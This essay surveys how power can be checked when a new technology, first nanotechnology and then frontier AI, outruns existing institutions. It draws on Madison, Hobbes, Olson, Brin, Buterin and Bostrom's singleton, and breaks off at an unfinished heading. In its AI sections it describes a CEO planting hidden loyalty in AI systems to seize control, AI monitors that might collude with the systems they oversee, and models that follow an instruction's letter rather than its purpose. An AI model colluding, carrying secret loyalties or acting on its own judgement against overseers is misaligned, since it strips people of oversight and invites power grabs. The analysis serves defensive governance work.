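# Checks and balances on power in the early period of a technological transition

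## The question and its origins

Some new technologies give their first holders a means of force or production that nobody else has. For example, a state might get a weapon that its neighbours cannot stop, or a company might get a way of making goods that no competitor can match. Courts, armies, rival states and markets ordinarily restrain such actors because together they are strong enough to do so, but during a technological transition they may not have the new technology. This raises three questions: whether anyone can balance the new power from the start, who takes over if nobody can, and how people without it live in the meantime.

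This happened in Europe in the late Middle Ages. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, an outline that draws on Michael Mann's historical sociology, describes how foot soldiers with spears, fighting in close formation, beat mounted nobles in several battles between 1302 and 1315. The nobles, who until then had dominated the peasantry with their own forces, now needed the state to provide a standing army to protect their lands. Heavy guns that could destroy castles came soon after, and from then on only states with large armies survived. Lords could no longer defy a king from behind their walls, but kings still needed them, because large armies were expensive and only states with the loyalty of lords and merchants could afford them.

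### Terms

A *transition* is the period in which a new technology changes who can coerce, produce or defend, but lasting rules for the technology do not yet exist. It ends with a *settlement*, an arrangement of power that the main parties expect to last and have reason to keep. A conquest might count as a settlement if the losers come to have more to gain from peace than from revolt. A truce does not count if one side plans to break it once its new weapons are ready.

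A *power vacuum* exists where no one reliably enforces rules or protects people, whether in a territory or an activity. After the Roman Empire collapsed, its western lands came close to this. Domhoff describes many small, weak states there, whose lords controlled the peasants through their own armed strength while the Catholic Church supplied most of the common norms. Peasants seldom had a court that could overrule their lord.

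The *offence-defence balance* is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending. If a defender must spend ten coins to stop an attack that costs one, the balance favours attackers, and whoever strikes first has a large advantage. Siege guns shifted the balance against anyone who relied on a castle.

A *balance of power* is different from *checks and balances*, and either can exist without the other. Power is balanced when no party can overpower the opposition the others can muster. Checks and balances are rules within one system that let one office or body block, inspect or remove another. The United States and the Soviet Union balanced each other for four decades, but this did nothing to protect Soviet citizens from the Soviet police. Conversely, a country may have independent courts and a legislature that can dismiss the government, yet be so much stronger than its neighbours that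 they cannot resist it. Checks also depend on strength of some kind, since a court can stop a general only if enough soldiers will side with the court.

### Four sources of power

A new technology need not affect every kind of power equally. In *The Sources of Social Power*, his four-volume history, Mann defines power as the "capacity to get others to do things that they would otherwise not do" and traces it to four kinds of organisation.

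*Ideological* power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Domhoff's example is the Catholic Church, which won loyalty and money by answering questions about death, guilt and the purpose of life. *Economic* power comes from extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming the produce of nature, and industrial capitalism has been its main modern form. *Military* power is organised physical violence, as when ancient armies took over newly arisen civilisations for their commanders' benefit. *Political* power is regulating a territory and settling disputes within it, and its scope can be modest. A European state around 1505 paid for the king's household and a few counsellors, administered justice, regulated trade across its borders, issued coin and fought an occasional war, and all of this took almost certainly less than one per cent of national wealth.

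Mann separates military power from the state, though most theorists treat it as part of the state. Domhoff gives Mann's historical reasons: the earliest states had little or no military capability, most later ones did not control every armed force in their territory, some armies made conquests that no state directed, and soldiers have often overthrown the politicians who officially commanded them. The distinction matters in practice for a new weapon, because the government that formally owns it may not be the party that can use it.

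Domhoff also stresses that holders of one kind of power can turn it into another. For example, merchants lent kings money for armies, and churches have raised their own armies. A technology that first gives its holders a lead in manufacturing may therefore later give them a lead in war or government, and a regulator who watches only the market could miss the change.

Mann also distinguishes *collective* power, which people gain by cooperating, from *distributive* power, which some hold over others. Science has greatly increased collective power, but in his view it has "very little distributive power" of its own, because scientists put their results at the service of those who already hold power. His example is nuclear energy, which economic, political and military power holders took control of. If he is right, the people to worry about in a transition are mostly those who pay the inventors.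 The claim fits a government weapons laboratory well, but it fits less well when a company does the research, owns the result and sells it.

### The nanotechnology debate

The question took its present form among people who expected what they called *molecular manufacturing*, in which automated systems would put every molecule of a product in a chosen position. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) imagined portable appliances that would each make their own weight in goods every day. If the appliances could build copies of themselves, their number could double daily, and one would become about a billion in thirty days, as long as raw material and energy lasted. They could make weapons as easily as household goods.

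The first book to examine the prospect was *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. For defence, he proposed an *active shield*, a network of protective machines that is in place before an attack, detects it and reacts to it. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a much later text from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with long ties to the nanotechnology debate, compares these machines to the white blood cells of an immune system. Like an immune system, the shield would react without waiting for a parliament or a general staff to meet, which would take too long when an attack can multiply overnight. But a shield that can stop every attacker is stronger than everyone it protects, and somebody has to control it or design the rules by which it runs.

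Early writers did not expect protective systems to be ready when the technology arrived. A book chapter hosted by the Foresight Institute describes how regulation might work in the meantime. Researchers could experiment almost freely inside sealed miniature laboratories that only information could leave. A wall one centimetre thick around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across is, in proportion, like a wall kilometres thick around a person. Outside the laboratories, manufacturing systems that could not copy themselves would make only approved products. The chapter assumes that someone would eventually evade the rules and build new weapons anyway, so regulation was meant chiefly to allow time to develop protective systems. It also says policy should weigh abuse by private persons against abuse by governments, since cheap manufacturing would make surveillance cheap too, and "the watchers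 themselves often aren't very well watched".

All this assumes a regulator whom the holders of the technology will obey. An undated scenario from the Foresight Institute describes a world without one. Japan builds the first molecular manipulator in a government-funded laboratory and keeps the methods secret for commercial reasons. A European project succeeds next, and the United States follows a year later with Defense Department money. No great power is especially hostile, and all have been in a peaceful alliance for years. But military planners have to consider what others could do more than what they intend, and in war games they keep finding strategies by which the leading power could safely pre-empt all its opponents at once. Defences look possible in principle "but not in time". The story ends before it is clear whether the negotiators or the weapons developers will finish first. Nobody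 in it wants a war, but secrecy, trade rivalry and an offence-defence balance that favours the first mover are enough to create the danger of one.

Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix took up this worry at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small nonprofit they ran, which began work in December 2002. Its aim, according to WorldChanging's *Revolution in a Box* (2006), was to see the planet safely through the nanotechnology era. In a 2005 article, Treder argued that molecular manufacturing would weaken trade and nuclear deterrence, two restraints that had so far prevented a third world war. Countries that can make everything they need at home have less reason to stay on good terms with others. Nuclear deterrence works partly because building a nuclear arsenal takes a huge industrial effort that outsiders can track. A molecular arsenal might be built overnight from a design file, so no government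 could know what its neighbour would have next month. That uncertainty might make some governments cautious and tempt others to strike early. Treder also expected the technology to spread inside countries, leading to repeated coups, civil wars, and the breakup of nations into "hostile, unpredictable, immensely powerful tribes".

### Phoenix's argument

A year later, Phoenix (2006), the Center's director of research, put the problem in its most general form in *The Need For Limits*. KurzweilAI.net published the essay on 24 March 2006, three days before the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* did. The essay starts from the claim that any active system without limits goes out of control. His simplest example is an animal population that grows exponentially until it exhausts its resources and crashes. Human societies have always had external limits. Nations limited one another; geography, climate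 and disease limited populations; and a society that stayed stable long enough could also develop a morality that limited its members.

He then turns to the plans for managing molecular manufacturing, including those of his own organisation. Many assume, usually implicitly, that officials will carry them out within a larger system such as the rule of law. But a technology may be powerful enough that "its users can make their own law". Countries and institutions that adopt it will change beyond recognition, and those that do not will be comparatively powerless. These plans therefore rely on today's institutions, which the technology is about to outclass.

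Something else would have to supply the limits, and Phoenix considers several candidates. He thinks Enlightenment morality flourished while machines made a worker several times more productive, so that each person was valuable, and that it may fade as automation makes most of that work unnecessary. In his view, natural goodness fails because some people cheat, others join them to avoid being taken advantage of, and "the occasional saint" cannot stop the cheating from spreading. He doesn't expect much from digital abundance either. The internet lets people share without limit, but it has also filled with spam, phishing and viruses.

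Rivalry between leaders is the candidate that matters most here, because it is a balance of power. Phoenix rejects it because he thinks the contest would be unstable and winner-take-all, and so would end in massive oppression, no better than starting with a dictatorship. He also thinks computer-assisted design and attack would soon take over, which would be worse than all-out war between humans. Civilians would do badly in either case, because they would be a liability to a leader fighting such a war. They are easy to kill, and defending them takes major resources and oppressive changes to how they live.

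In his view, the only remaining possibility is for people to establish a most powerful system that limits itself and sets limits for everyone else. He lists three proposals: Drexler's active shield, an AI that governs, and his own idea of a government of people who have accepted changes to their biochemistry that restrain some human impulses. He complains that advocates of a governing AI have not explained how to build limits into it, and he admits that all three proposals have problems. Open communication and accountability might help, but only if someone maintains the infrastructure, the public keeps paying attention and investigators can trace a harm to whoever caused it. He also doubts that rulers will still listen to people once a nation can produce everything with almost no labour.

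Phoenix ends the essay with the problem of how to build near-absolute power that does not become corrupt, and he offers no solution. His own argument makes the problem very hard. If every system without outside limits goes wrong, the strongest system is in danger because nothing outside it can limit it. A promise to limit itself would need some mechanism that the holder of the power cannot simply switch off. Checks and balances inside the system are the obvious candidate, but he does not develop the idea.

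His step from rivalry to a single winner is also less well supported than the rest of his argument. He calls the outcome almost certain but doesn't explain how large a lead the winner needs, or why the losers could not combine. His colleague Treder had considered the same technology and predicted the opposite, a large number of armed states and tribes with none of them dominant. Which of them is right depends mainly on how fast the technology spreads and whether defence is cheaper than attack, neither of which could be measured in 2006. *From The Enlightenment to N-Lightenment* (May 2006) replied to his history, accepting the link between machines and Enlightenment thought but adding that the economic foundations of Europe changed in the same period. If so, the fate of Enlightenment values may depend on more than how productive each worker is.

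### From nanotechnology to AI

Molecular manufacturing did not arrive as its advocates expected. Treder wrote in 2005 of the "very near future". Three years later, in *Underrating the Mid-Range*, Treder (2008) expected dangers to outgrow the human capacity to manage them five to twenty years ahead, between 2013 and 2028, after which that capacity might catch up for good. Most of that period has passed, and the Foresight Institute itself, in its text on defence written after the Covid-19 pandemic, calls advanced nanotechnology "likely still many years off". This record is a reason to distrust confident dates for any transition. Phoenix's reasoning still stands because it is conditional: if any kind of technology puts its users beyond the reach of existing institutions, the problem of limiting their power follows.

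The philosopher Nick Bostrom was among those who extended the reasoning from nanotechnology to AI. He had presented an early version of his paper on threats to human survival at a Foresight gathering, as he explained in Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. In the finished paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) names both nanotechnology and machine intelligence as radically transforming technologies, and asks for a better understanding of the "transition dynamics" from a human to a "posthuman" society. Bostrom (2009) paired the two again, citing Drexler on molecular weapons that might dwarf thermonuclear bombs and then turning to superintelligent machines whose actions could determine the future of humanity. Drexler himself became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and began working on AI risk, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*.

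By 2025 the argument had reached *frontier AI*, the most capable AI systems at a given date. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March, said that rapid advances in AI were beginning to reshape national security and could "rupture the balance of power". It reported that AI researchers now anticipated superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and also warned that capable AI hackers and virologists could spread to rogue actors. In September, RAND's collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examined the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), particularly by the United States and China. Its contributors discussed whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before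 AGI or from the race itself, and whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. The second dispute resembles the one between Phoenix and Treder, which concerned a different technology.

There are four competing views of how such a transition goes. The most hopeful is that rivals can balance the new power from the start, provided that several parties hold it and their defences monitor one another. Others hold that one power must come first, and that only a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent threats to its own rule, could then set limits for everyone else. A more pessimistic view is that conflict comes before any settlement because of the *commitment problem*, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain later. Some think that existing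 institutions can keep working if change is slow enough for laws, regulators and alliances to keep up.

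## The view that power can be balanced from the start

Supporters of an early balance want to divide a new power before anyone has much of it, because people who already hold power rarely agree to share it. Their model is a constitution, which sets up offices to restrain one another before anyone occupies them. Federalist No. 51, the best-known explanation of how such offices restrain one another, appeared in a New York newspaper on 6 February 1788, while the American states were still debating whether to ratify the federal constitution.

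### Madison's mechanism

Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, argues that written limits on each branch will not stop one branch from taking over the powers of another. (Hamilton also claimed the essay, but internal evidence points to Madison.) Each branch needs the means to resist, and its members need a personal motive to use them. For example, if the legislature could cut judges' pay whenever it disliked a ruling, judges would learn to please it, so their pay must not depend on the legislature. For the same reason, the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another. Once officials are independent, "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". A judge who cares about her own standing will defend her court's rights, which benefits the public even if she isn't especially virtuous.

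Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in a republic, so he proposed splitting it into two chambers that voters would choose in different ways. He thought the weaker executive needed strengthening, but doubted that an absolute veto would be enough, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. The federal system added a "double security", since the states and the national government would check each other while each also checked itself. He regarded these checks as a supplement to elections, the primary control on government.

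A new technology can change which branch of government is strongest. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay written in a personal capacity, says that the American legislature and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive. They may be unable to check an executive that works at the speed of AI. Madison's reasoning suggests splitting up the executive's AI systems and giving the other two branches good systems of their own.

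One part of Madison's argument fits a technological transition less well. He thought a large republic would be safer than a small one because it would contain so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom unite to oppress the rest. But the same conditions can also make it hard for people to unite against a single strong party.

### Rivalry among machines

David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, extends Madison's idea beyond government. He argues that people are bad at seeing their own errors but good at seeing their rivals' errors, so a society should let rivals expose one another. He calls this *reciprocal accountability* and believes it is how modern societies overcame rule by kings, priests and lords. In *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that moral rules never worked well until former serfs and subjects had practical tools for holding the powerful to account.

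Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, names five arenas where regulated competition has worked, though imperfectly: markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. He wants to add AI as a sixth and sets three conditions. The most capable AIs must be separate individuals, because systems that one company or politburo controls can't be rivals. They need rewards, such as memory or processor time, for exposing one another's faults. An AI that grows and behaves well should be allowed to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that none gets too big to compete fairly. This last condition resembles Madison's division of the legislature. Brin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that people could start by refusing to do business with any AI that lacks a verifiable identity, and then set AIs against each other as clients already do with lawyers.

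The historical argument is good but incomplete. All five arenas have referees whom the players cannot easily overpower. For example, a company that loses a lawsuit pays because the state would otherwise seize its assets. Brin agrees that competition needs rules and referees, and he expects politics to supply them. But Phoenix's doubt about whether existing institutions can keep control applies to these referees too.

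It is also unclear why an AI would want to take part. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* reports the writer Michael Anissimov's objection that Brin treats AIs too much like people. Anissimov argues that humans care about belonging to a community because they evolved in social groups, and that an AI would not care unless someone built that motive into it. The reply in the same article is that Brin's scheme does not rely on gratitude, because civilisation offers such large advantages that an AI would have no other rational choice. That seems right for an AI that needs human suppliers, courts and customers, but it is much less convincing for one that could take what it wanted, and the main reason for wanting a balance is to guard against such an AI.

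### Fragmentation and defence

Spreading power also helps a society survive mistakes. In the early Covid-19 lockdowns, grocery shops still had food because huge numbers of firms and individuals adjusted separately. If one supplier had made a bad decision, its customers could have bought from another.

The argument for fragmented power extends to threats to civilisation as a whole. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI are dangerous mainly because they can give a few people enormous destructive power. A malevolent AI with very little power would be a minor problem, but a powerful AI that faithfully obeys a cruel owner could be a disaster. Fragmentation has drawbacks, since backup systems need more hardware and democracies decide slowly. Concentrated systems are often more efficient, so competition will tend to produce them unless people deliberately accept the drawbacks of fragmentation.

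Someone would still have to stop the dangerous systems that are built anyway. If one AI did this for everyone, it would raise the same problem as Drexler's active shield. Many AIs might share the job, as human police officers do. But an AI can copy itself and need not die, so one member of an AI police force could outgrow the rest in a way no human officer can. Designers might give AIs limited lifespans or make their copies imperfect, but this would work only if nobody could run an AI without these limits, and that would be very hard to guarantee.

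Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make attacks less likely to succeed. In his essay "My techno-optimism", published on 27 November 2023 according to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, he proposes *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves instead of slowing technology in general. According to ChainCatcher's summary, he thinks the darkest times in history often come when attack is much easier than defence, for example when making a virus is easier than developing a vaccine.

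The "d" has several meanings. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the programme as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". Unchained, another cryptocurrency outlet, explains that Buterin sees these aims as linked, because a decentralised society has less reason to attack others, which in turn helps democracy. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, reports that the idea inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for companies working on defensive technology.

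Buterin's 2025 essay also covers what to do if defence does not keep up. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025), he would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable. He would also prepare a global "soft pause" in industrial hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. The pause fits awkwardly with the rest of his programme, because whoever controlled it could decide when everyone else may use advanced AI. That control would itself need checks.

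### Dividing control of AI

More specific proposals try to stop one person or group from controlling the AI systems that a government, army or economy depends on. The simplest is to use several independent suppliers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a company whose chief executive secretly makes its AI systems loyal to him. If the company is far ahead of its competitors, it may become almost the only supplier to the government and the military, and he could later take control of both. With several suppliers, a hidden loyalty would affect only some of the systems, and the others could help find it. This protection disappears if the suppliers all build on the same underlying model. Sharing a model lets engineers fix a flaw once for everyone, but a loyalty hidden in that model would affect every system built on it.

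Another proposal is to share capabilities among stakeholders, so that those who oversee a powerful office have AI as good as the office's own. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* argues that oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens should have strong models. An official can hide wrongdoing among more documents than a human investigator can read, but an AI can read them all. People can also erase an AI monitor's memory afterwards, so they could let it see more secret material than they would show a human. *Liberty by Design*, a book-length text written in 2025, likewise proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to expand their oversight while humans remain in charge. It says they must do this before strong AI arrives, because citizens may be too weak to demand it later.

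AI oversight works only if the monitor does not side with the system it is watching. According to the July 2026 essay, current models failed in limited ways, such as following the letter of an instruction while ignoring its purpose, and did not collude in pursuit of a hidden goal. The essay conceded that more capable models might collude. If they did, adding more monitors of the same kind would not help.

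A third device is to require several parties to approve grave actions, such as launching an attack or shutting down a national network. This blocks a lone commander or owner, as long as the others are free to refuse. Madison's worry about the veto applies here too, since people may approve routine requests without much thought and abuse their power to refuse in an emergency. The approvers also need some way to judge the request for themselves. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes a British welfare system that wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the decisions because the staff relied on the same opaque system, so requiring a human signature would have added little.

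The last device is to build AI that follows the law rather than its operator. Hadshar gives the example of a head of state who has government AI systems trained to be loyal to him personally. If he tried to cancel an election, those systems, which would make up much of his workforce, would help him break the law. A system trained to put the constitution first would refuse. However, it would not stop a leader who changed the law first, or who did something harmful that the law already allowed. The July 2026 essay points out that existing limits on government did not anticipate what AI can do, such as identifying anonymous people or making high-stakes decisions about huge numbers of people.

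The same essay warns against relying on an AI's own judgement to prevent a seizure of power. A system inside a classified facility knows little about what is happening outside, and armed forces will insist on predictable rules. The essay also opposes an AI that leaks secrets whenever it believes its superiors are doing wrong. These objections apply more strongly to broad moral discretion than to a few clear prohibitions. An order to cancel an election is easy to recognise, but a hundred lawful orders that together entrench a ruler are not, so outside oversight is probably necessary to guard against them.

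### A scheme with four actors

Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors try to fit such devices into one constitutional scheme. They think modern society already rests on a rough balance between the state, companies and the people, and they add some AI systems as a fourth actor, without claiming that AI is conscious or should have legal rights. They count something as an actor if others must adapt to what it does, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. A bank's fraud-detection system that freezes accounts might qualify, but a market would not, because it has no single source of decisions.

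The paper distinguishes five kinds of power: economic power, control of information, influence over how people interpret information, accepted authority and physical force. It then lists ways the actors can put pressure on one another. For example, people can refuse to use AI, the state can ban it or require a kill switch, and companies can limit its capabilities. The paper's examples of AI's "checks" on the other actors are strange, because they include price manipulation and misinformation that undermines the state. These would help AI gain power over others but do little to restrain abuse.

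The paper's institutional proposals are more useful. Some would spread decisions out by letting communities veto the use of an AI system in their area, keeping open-source, public and private development in competition, and making any authority given to AI expire unless someone renews it. Others, such as publicly owned AI infrastructure and independent overseers who can demand evidence, need a strong centre. The paper argues for both, on the grounds that too much central control is likely to be brittle and too little is likely to cause races and fragmentation.

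Madison's test shows a problem with counting AI as a separate actor. He wanted each branch to have a will of its own, which meant keeping the other branches out of its appointments. A company that trains an AI, owns it and can change it at any time has far more influence over it than any president has over a judge. Until that changes, an AI system will usually strengthen whoever controls it. Brin proposes making AIs independent, while the July 2026 essay proposes keeping them as tools and giving more people access to them. The second approach seems safer as long as nobody can be confident about what an independent AI would do.

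### How many rivals it takes

Even a wide spread of power does not guarantee a balance. Suppose the strongest actor has 40 units of power and everyone else has 60 between them. If the others combine their power with 60 per cent effectiveness, they can use only 36 units and fail to stop the leader. At 80 per cent, they can use 48, which is enough. But once the leader holds 55 of the 100 units, the remaining 45 are too few even with perfect cooperation.

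If the leader's share is *s*, the others need an effectiveness of at least *s*/(1 − *s*) to match it. The effectiveness they need to defend themselves also depends on the offence-defence balance. If one unit of defence can stop *d* units of attack, they need at least *s*/(*d*(1 − *s*)) to hold off an attack by the leader. The table shows the result for different values, which are again only illustrative.

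| Leader's share | Effectiveness needed if defence is weak (*d* = 0.5) | If attack and defence are equal (*d* = 1) | If defence is strong (*d* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 43% | 29% |
| 40% | impossible | 67% | 44% |
| 45% | impossible | 82% | 55% |
| 50% | impossible | 100% | 67% |
| 55% | impossible | impossible | 81% |

This is the best argument for Buterin's programme. With strong defences, the others can hold off a leader who has more than half of all power, and they can hold off a smaller one even if they cooperate rather badly. With weak defences, a leader with 40 per cent wins even if everyone else cooperates perfectly. Phoenix's essay left open when to expect a single winner. The table suggests he would be right to expect one when the leader is far ahead, defences are weak, or the others coordinate badly.

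Real coalitions can coordinate badly for several reasons. Hadshar worries that people may not understand what is happening in time, because technology changes too fast or because the powerful deliberately confuse them. She also expects leading organisations to make deals with others in return for being left alone. Suppose the leader with 40 units persuades a rival with 15 to stay neutral. The remaining 45 units would then need to be 89 per cent effective instead of 67 per cent, if attack and defence are equal. Each coalition member would also rather leave the work of opposing the leader to the others.

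A single number also hides the differences between Mann's kinds of power. A company might have most of the world's best AI but no soldiers, and a government might be able to arrest its executives before the AI was any use in a fight. These differences can help the coalition, because its members may control things the leader needs. They also make shares of power hard to measure, so the others may not know how close they are to the point where cooperation is no longer enough.

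### When spreading power spreads weapons

The calculation above assumes that a dangerous actor has to overpower the others. But some weapons, such as engineered diseases, let someone kill millions without defeating anyone's army, and nobody can deter an attacker who does not care whether he survives. Giving everyone AI that can help build such weapons would therefore mainly help the most ruthless actor, since most of the others would never use them.

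The number of holders matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a one per cent chance per year of using the weapon, independently of the others. The chance that at least one uses it in a given year is about 5 per cent with five holders and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Even a small risk per holder therefore becomes serious once enough people have the weapon.

The objection is decisive against some ways of spreading power but not all. A capability can be divided, so that several parties must agree before anyone can use it, or copied, so that each party can use it alone. Publishing an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is copying, and the developer cannot recall the model later. The argument for fragmented power also favours division in this case, because a hundred copies of a catastrophic weapon give a hundred small groups catastrophic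 power.

Supporters of a balance can reply that copying is right only below some level of danger. The July 2026 essay gives a reason to judge each capability separately. It predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, though attackers may gain in the short run by adopting it first. AI makes it cheaper to find and fix bugs, and a small hospital that cannot afford security staff could have AI watch its network day and night. The essay is less sure about biological weapons. Besides advice, an attacker needs materials and equipment, which many people may be able to get.

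He therefore accepts that models should refuse some questions about biological weapons, mainly to gain time, because open models keep improving and will eventually make refusals less useful. Governments could use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks earlier and prepare to make vaccines faster. Where these defences work, more capable models become safe to share. A middle option between secrecy and publication is to let the public use a powerful model through a service that monitors for misuse. He thinks a hostile intelligence officer would fear detection more than a refusal. But the company running the service gains power over its users, because it can see what they do and cut them off.

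He wants narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. This would prevent governments from using vague fears to reserve AI for themselves, but it could fail if a danger became measurable only after a developer had published the model. Delaying a release unnecessarily is often a safer mistake than releasing too early, because nobody can take back a published model. Governments can lift restrictions later, but they do not always do so. In one of the essay's scenarios, a terrorist attack leads the United States to keep all new models from the public, and soon only AI companies and the security services have them.

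Somebody would have to set the level, and every obvious candidate has a stake in where it is set. AI companies know the most about their models, but they profit from releasing them and might also profit from restrictions on competitors. A government has legal authority, but it would probably exempt its own military, and it would be deciding how much power others may have to resist it. Madison would presumably divide the job. One body could measure the danger and another could set the limits, with neither appointing the other. The limits could expire unless a legislature renewed them. Independent overseers would also need access to the systems the government kept for itself.

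That might work in a country with strong institutions, and Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors say their scheme assumes a liberal democracy. Between countries, there is no legislature to renew the limits and no court that can enforce them. A government that ignored the limits would keep the dangerous capability while those that complied gave it up.

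## The view that one power must come first

A government that breaks a limit on dangerous technology has little to fear if nobody is strong enough to punish it. Some thinkers therefore believe that people must establish a power that can enforce rules before they can usefully argue about how to restrain that power.

### Hobbes's argument

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote the best-known version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). In the ten years before the book appeared, England went through a civil war, executed its king and became a republic that depended on Oliver Cromwell's army. Hobbes begins with human equality. He accepts that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but points out that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so strength alone makes nobody safe.

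Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (which then meant distrust) makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation. Distrust is the hardest to remove because it doesn't require bad intentions. Two farmers may want only to keep their own land, but if each knows the other could kill him in his sleep, both have a reason to strike first. A promise of peace doesn't help much if nobody will punish whoever breaks it. Hobbes concludes that people without a common power over them live in a war "of every man against every man". They accept a ruler because they want to survive and live better.

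A new technology can strengthen or weaken this argument. If it lets anyone kill thousands, people become more equal in Hobbes's sense and need a common power more. But if it makes its owner safe from everyone else, he no longer shares the fear that is supposed to bring people to an agreement. He may still want to rule, but he does not need to ask for anyone's consent.

### Roving and stationary bandits

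The American economist Mancur Olson doubted that large societies ever established order by agreement. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains that a band of 50 or 100 people can keep the peace voluntarily, because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a society of a million, a person who helps to keep order bears the whole burden of that effort but gets only about a millionth of the benefit. Olson thought the governments of large societies were usually founded by whoever was best at organising violence.

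Olson's example is China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a raider called White Wolf. Feng and his fellow warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, but most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the raiders. Olson calls a ruler like Feng a *stationary bandit*. Because he stays in one place, he gains from letting his subjects produce and from stopping others from robbing or killing them.

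To see how much difference this makes, suppose output is 100 × (1 − *t*), where *t* is the tax rate, so that people produce less as taxes rise. The ruler then collects 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*). The numbers are illustrative and not Olson's.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler takes | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
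| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ruler who stays collects the most revenue at a tax rate of 50 per cent, which leaves his subjects with 25 units of output. A passing raider takes everything he finds, and output collapses once people expect raids. The ruler's subjects are much better off, even if he is just as greedy as the raider. He will also pay for some public works, because he receives half of any extra output. He will build a road, for example, if it adds more than twice its cost.

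The model also shows how much output is lost when he is unchecked. Suppose the people in power were also ordinary producers and kept a third of all after-tax income. They would lose more from high taxes than he does, so their best rate would be 25 per cent, and output would be 75 instead of 50. Olson uses similar reasoning to explain why a governing majority takes less than an autocrat, even if it is equally selfish.

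To gain from leaving property alone, a ruler must also expect a long reign. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last twenty years would collect 200 by leaving it alone. If he expects to last three years, he would collect only 30, so he gains more by seizing the mill. He can promise not to, but no judge can hold him to it. Succession makes this worse because any body strong enough to choose the next ruler could also remove the present one, so an autocrat has good reason not to allow one. Olson says history has no example of a long, unbroken series of absolute rulers who always respected property and contracts.

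This is a serious problem for the view when it is applied to a technological transition, because the holder of a new weapon may expect rivals to copy it within a year. Like the ruler with three years left, he might do better to take what he can while his lead lasts.

Olson's model also assumes that rulers want revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that rulers are often nothing like profit-maximisers, and gives Stalin and Mao as examples. Olson partly anticipates this, saying that the main harms of autocracy come from rulers' appetite for military power, prestige and territory. His model would still hold if such a ruler needed a productive country to pay for his armies. But it assumes that the ruler lives off what his subjects produce, and if machines produced it instead, he would have much less reason to leave his subjects anything.

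### The singleton

Olson's ruler still has foreign rivals, so the world remains in something like the condition that Hobbes feared. A singleton, which could prevent any threat to its rule, would end that condition. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, adds that it would control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Even a moral code might qualify, if people everywhere enforced it by favouring those who followed it.

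All of these could solve problems that separate powers may be unable to solve. Two countries may both prefer to stop an arms race, for example, but neither can safely stop first. A singleton could order both to stop. It could also prevent one state or group from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. Bostrom adds that a singleton set up before anyone had such a lead might share the benefits more fairly than one the winner set up afterwards.

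The main drawback is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. When one country adopts a disastrous economic system today, its people can emigrate, other countries can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better-run places. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton. Such a singleton might also last forever if it had good enough surveillance or technology for controlling minds. A good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, but a bad one would have little reason to.

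Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. Part of his evidence is that human organisation has grown from small bands to city-states, nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence, because it fits a world of a few large powers just as well as a world with one. He also warns that trying to create a singleton by force, while others still have significant power, could do great harm.

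### The vulnerable world hypothesis

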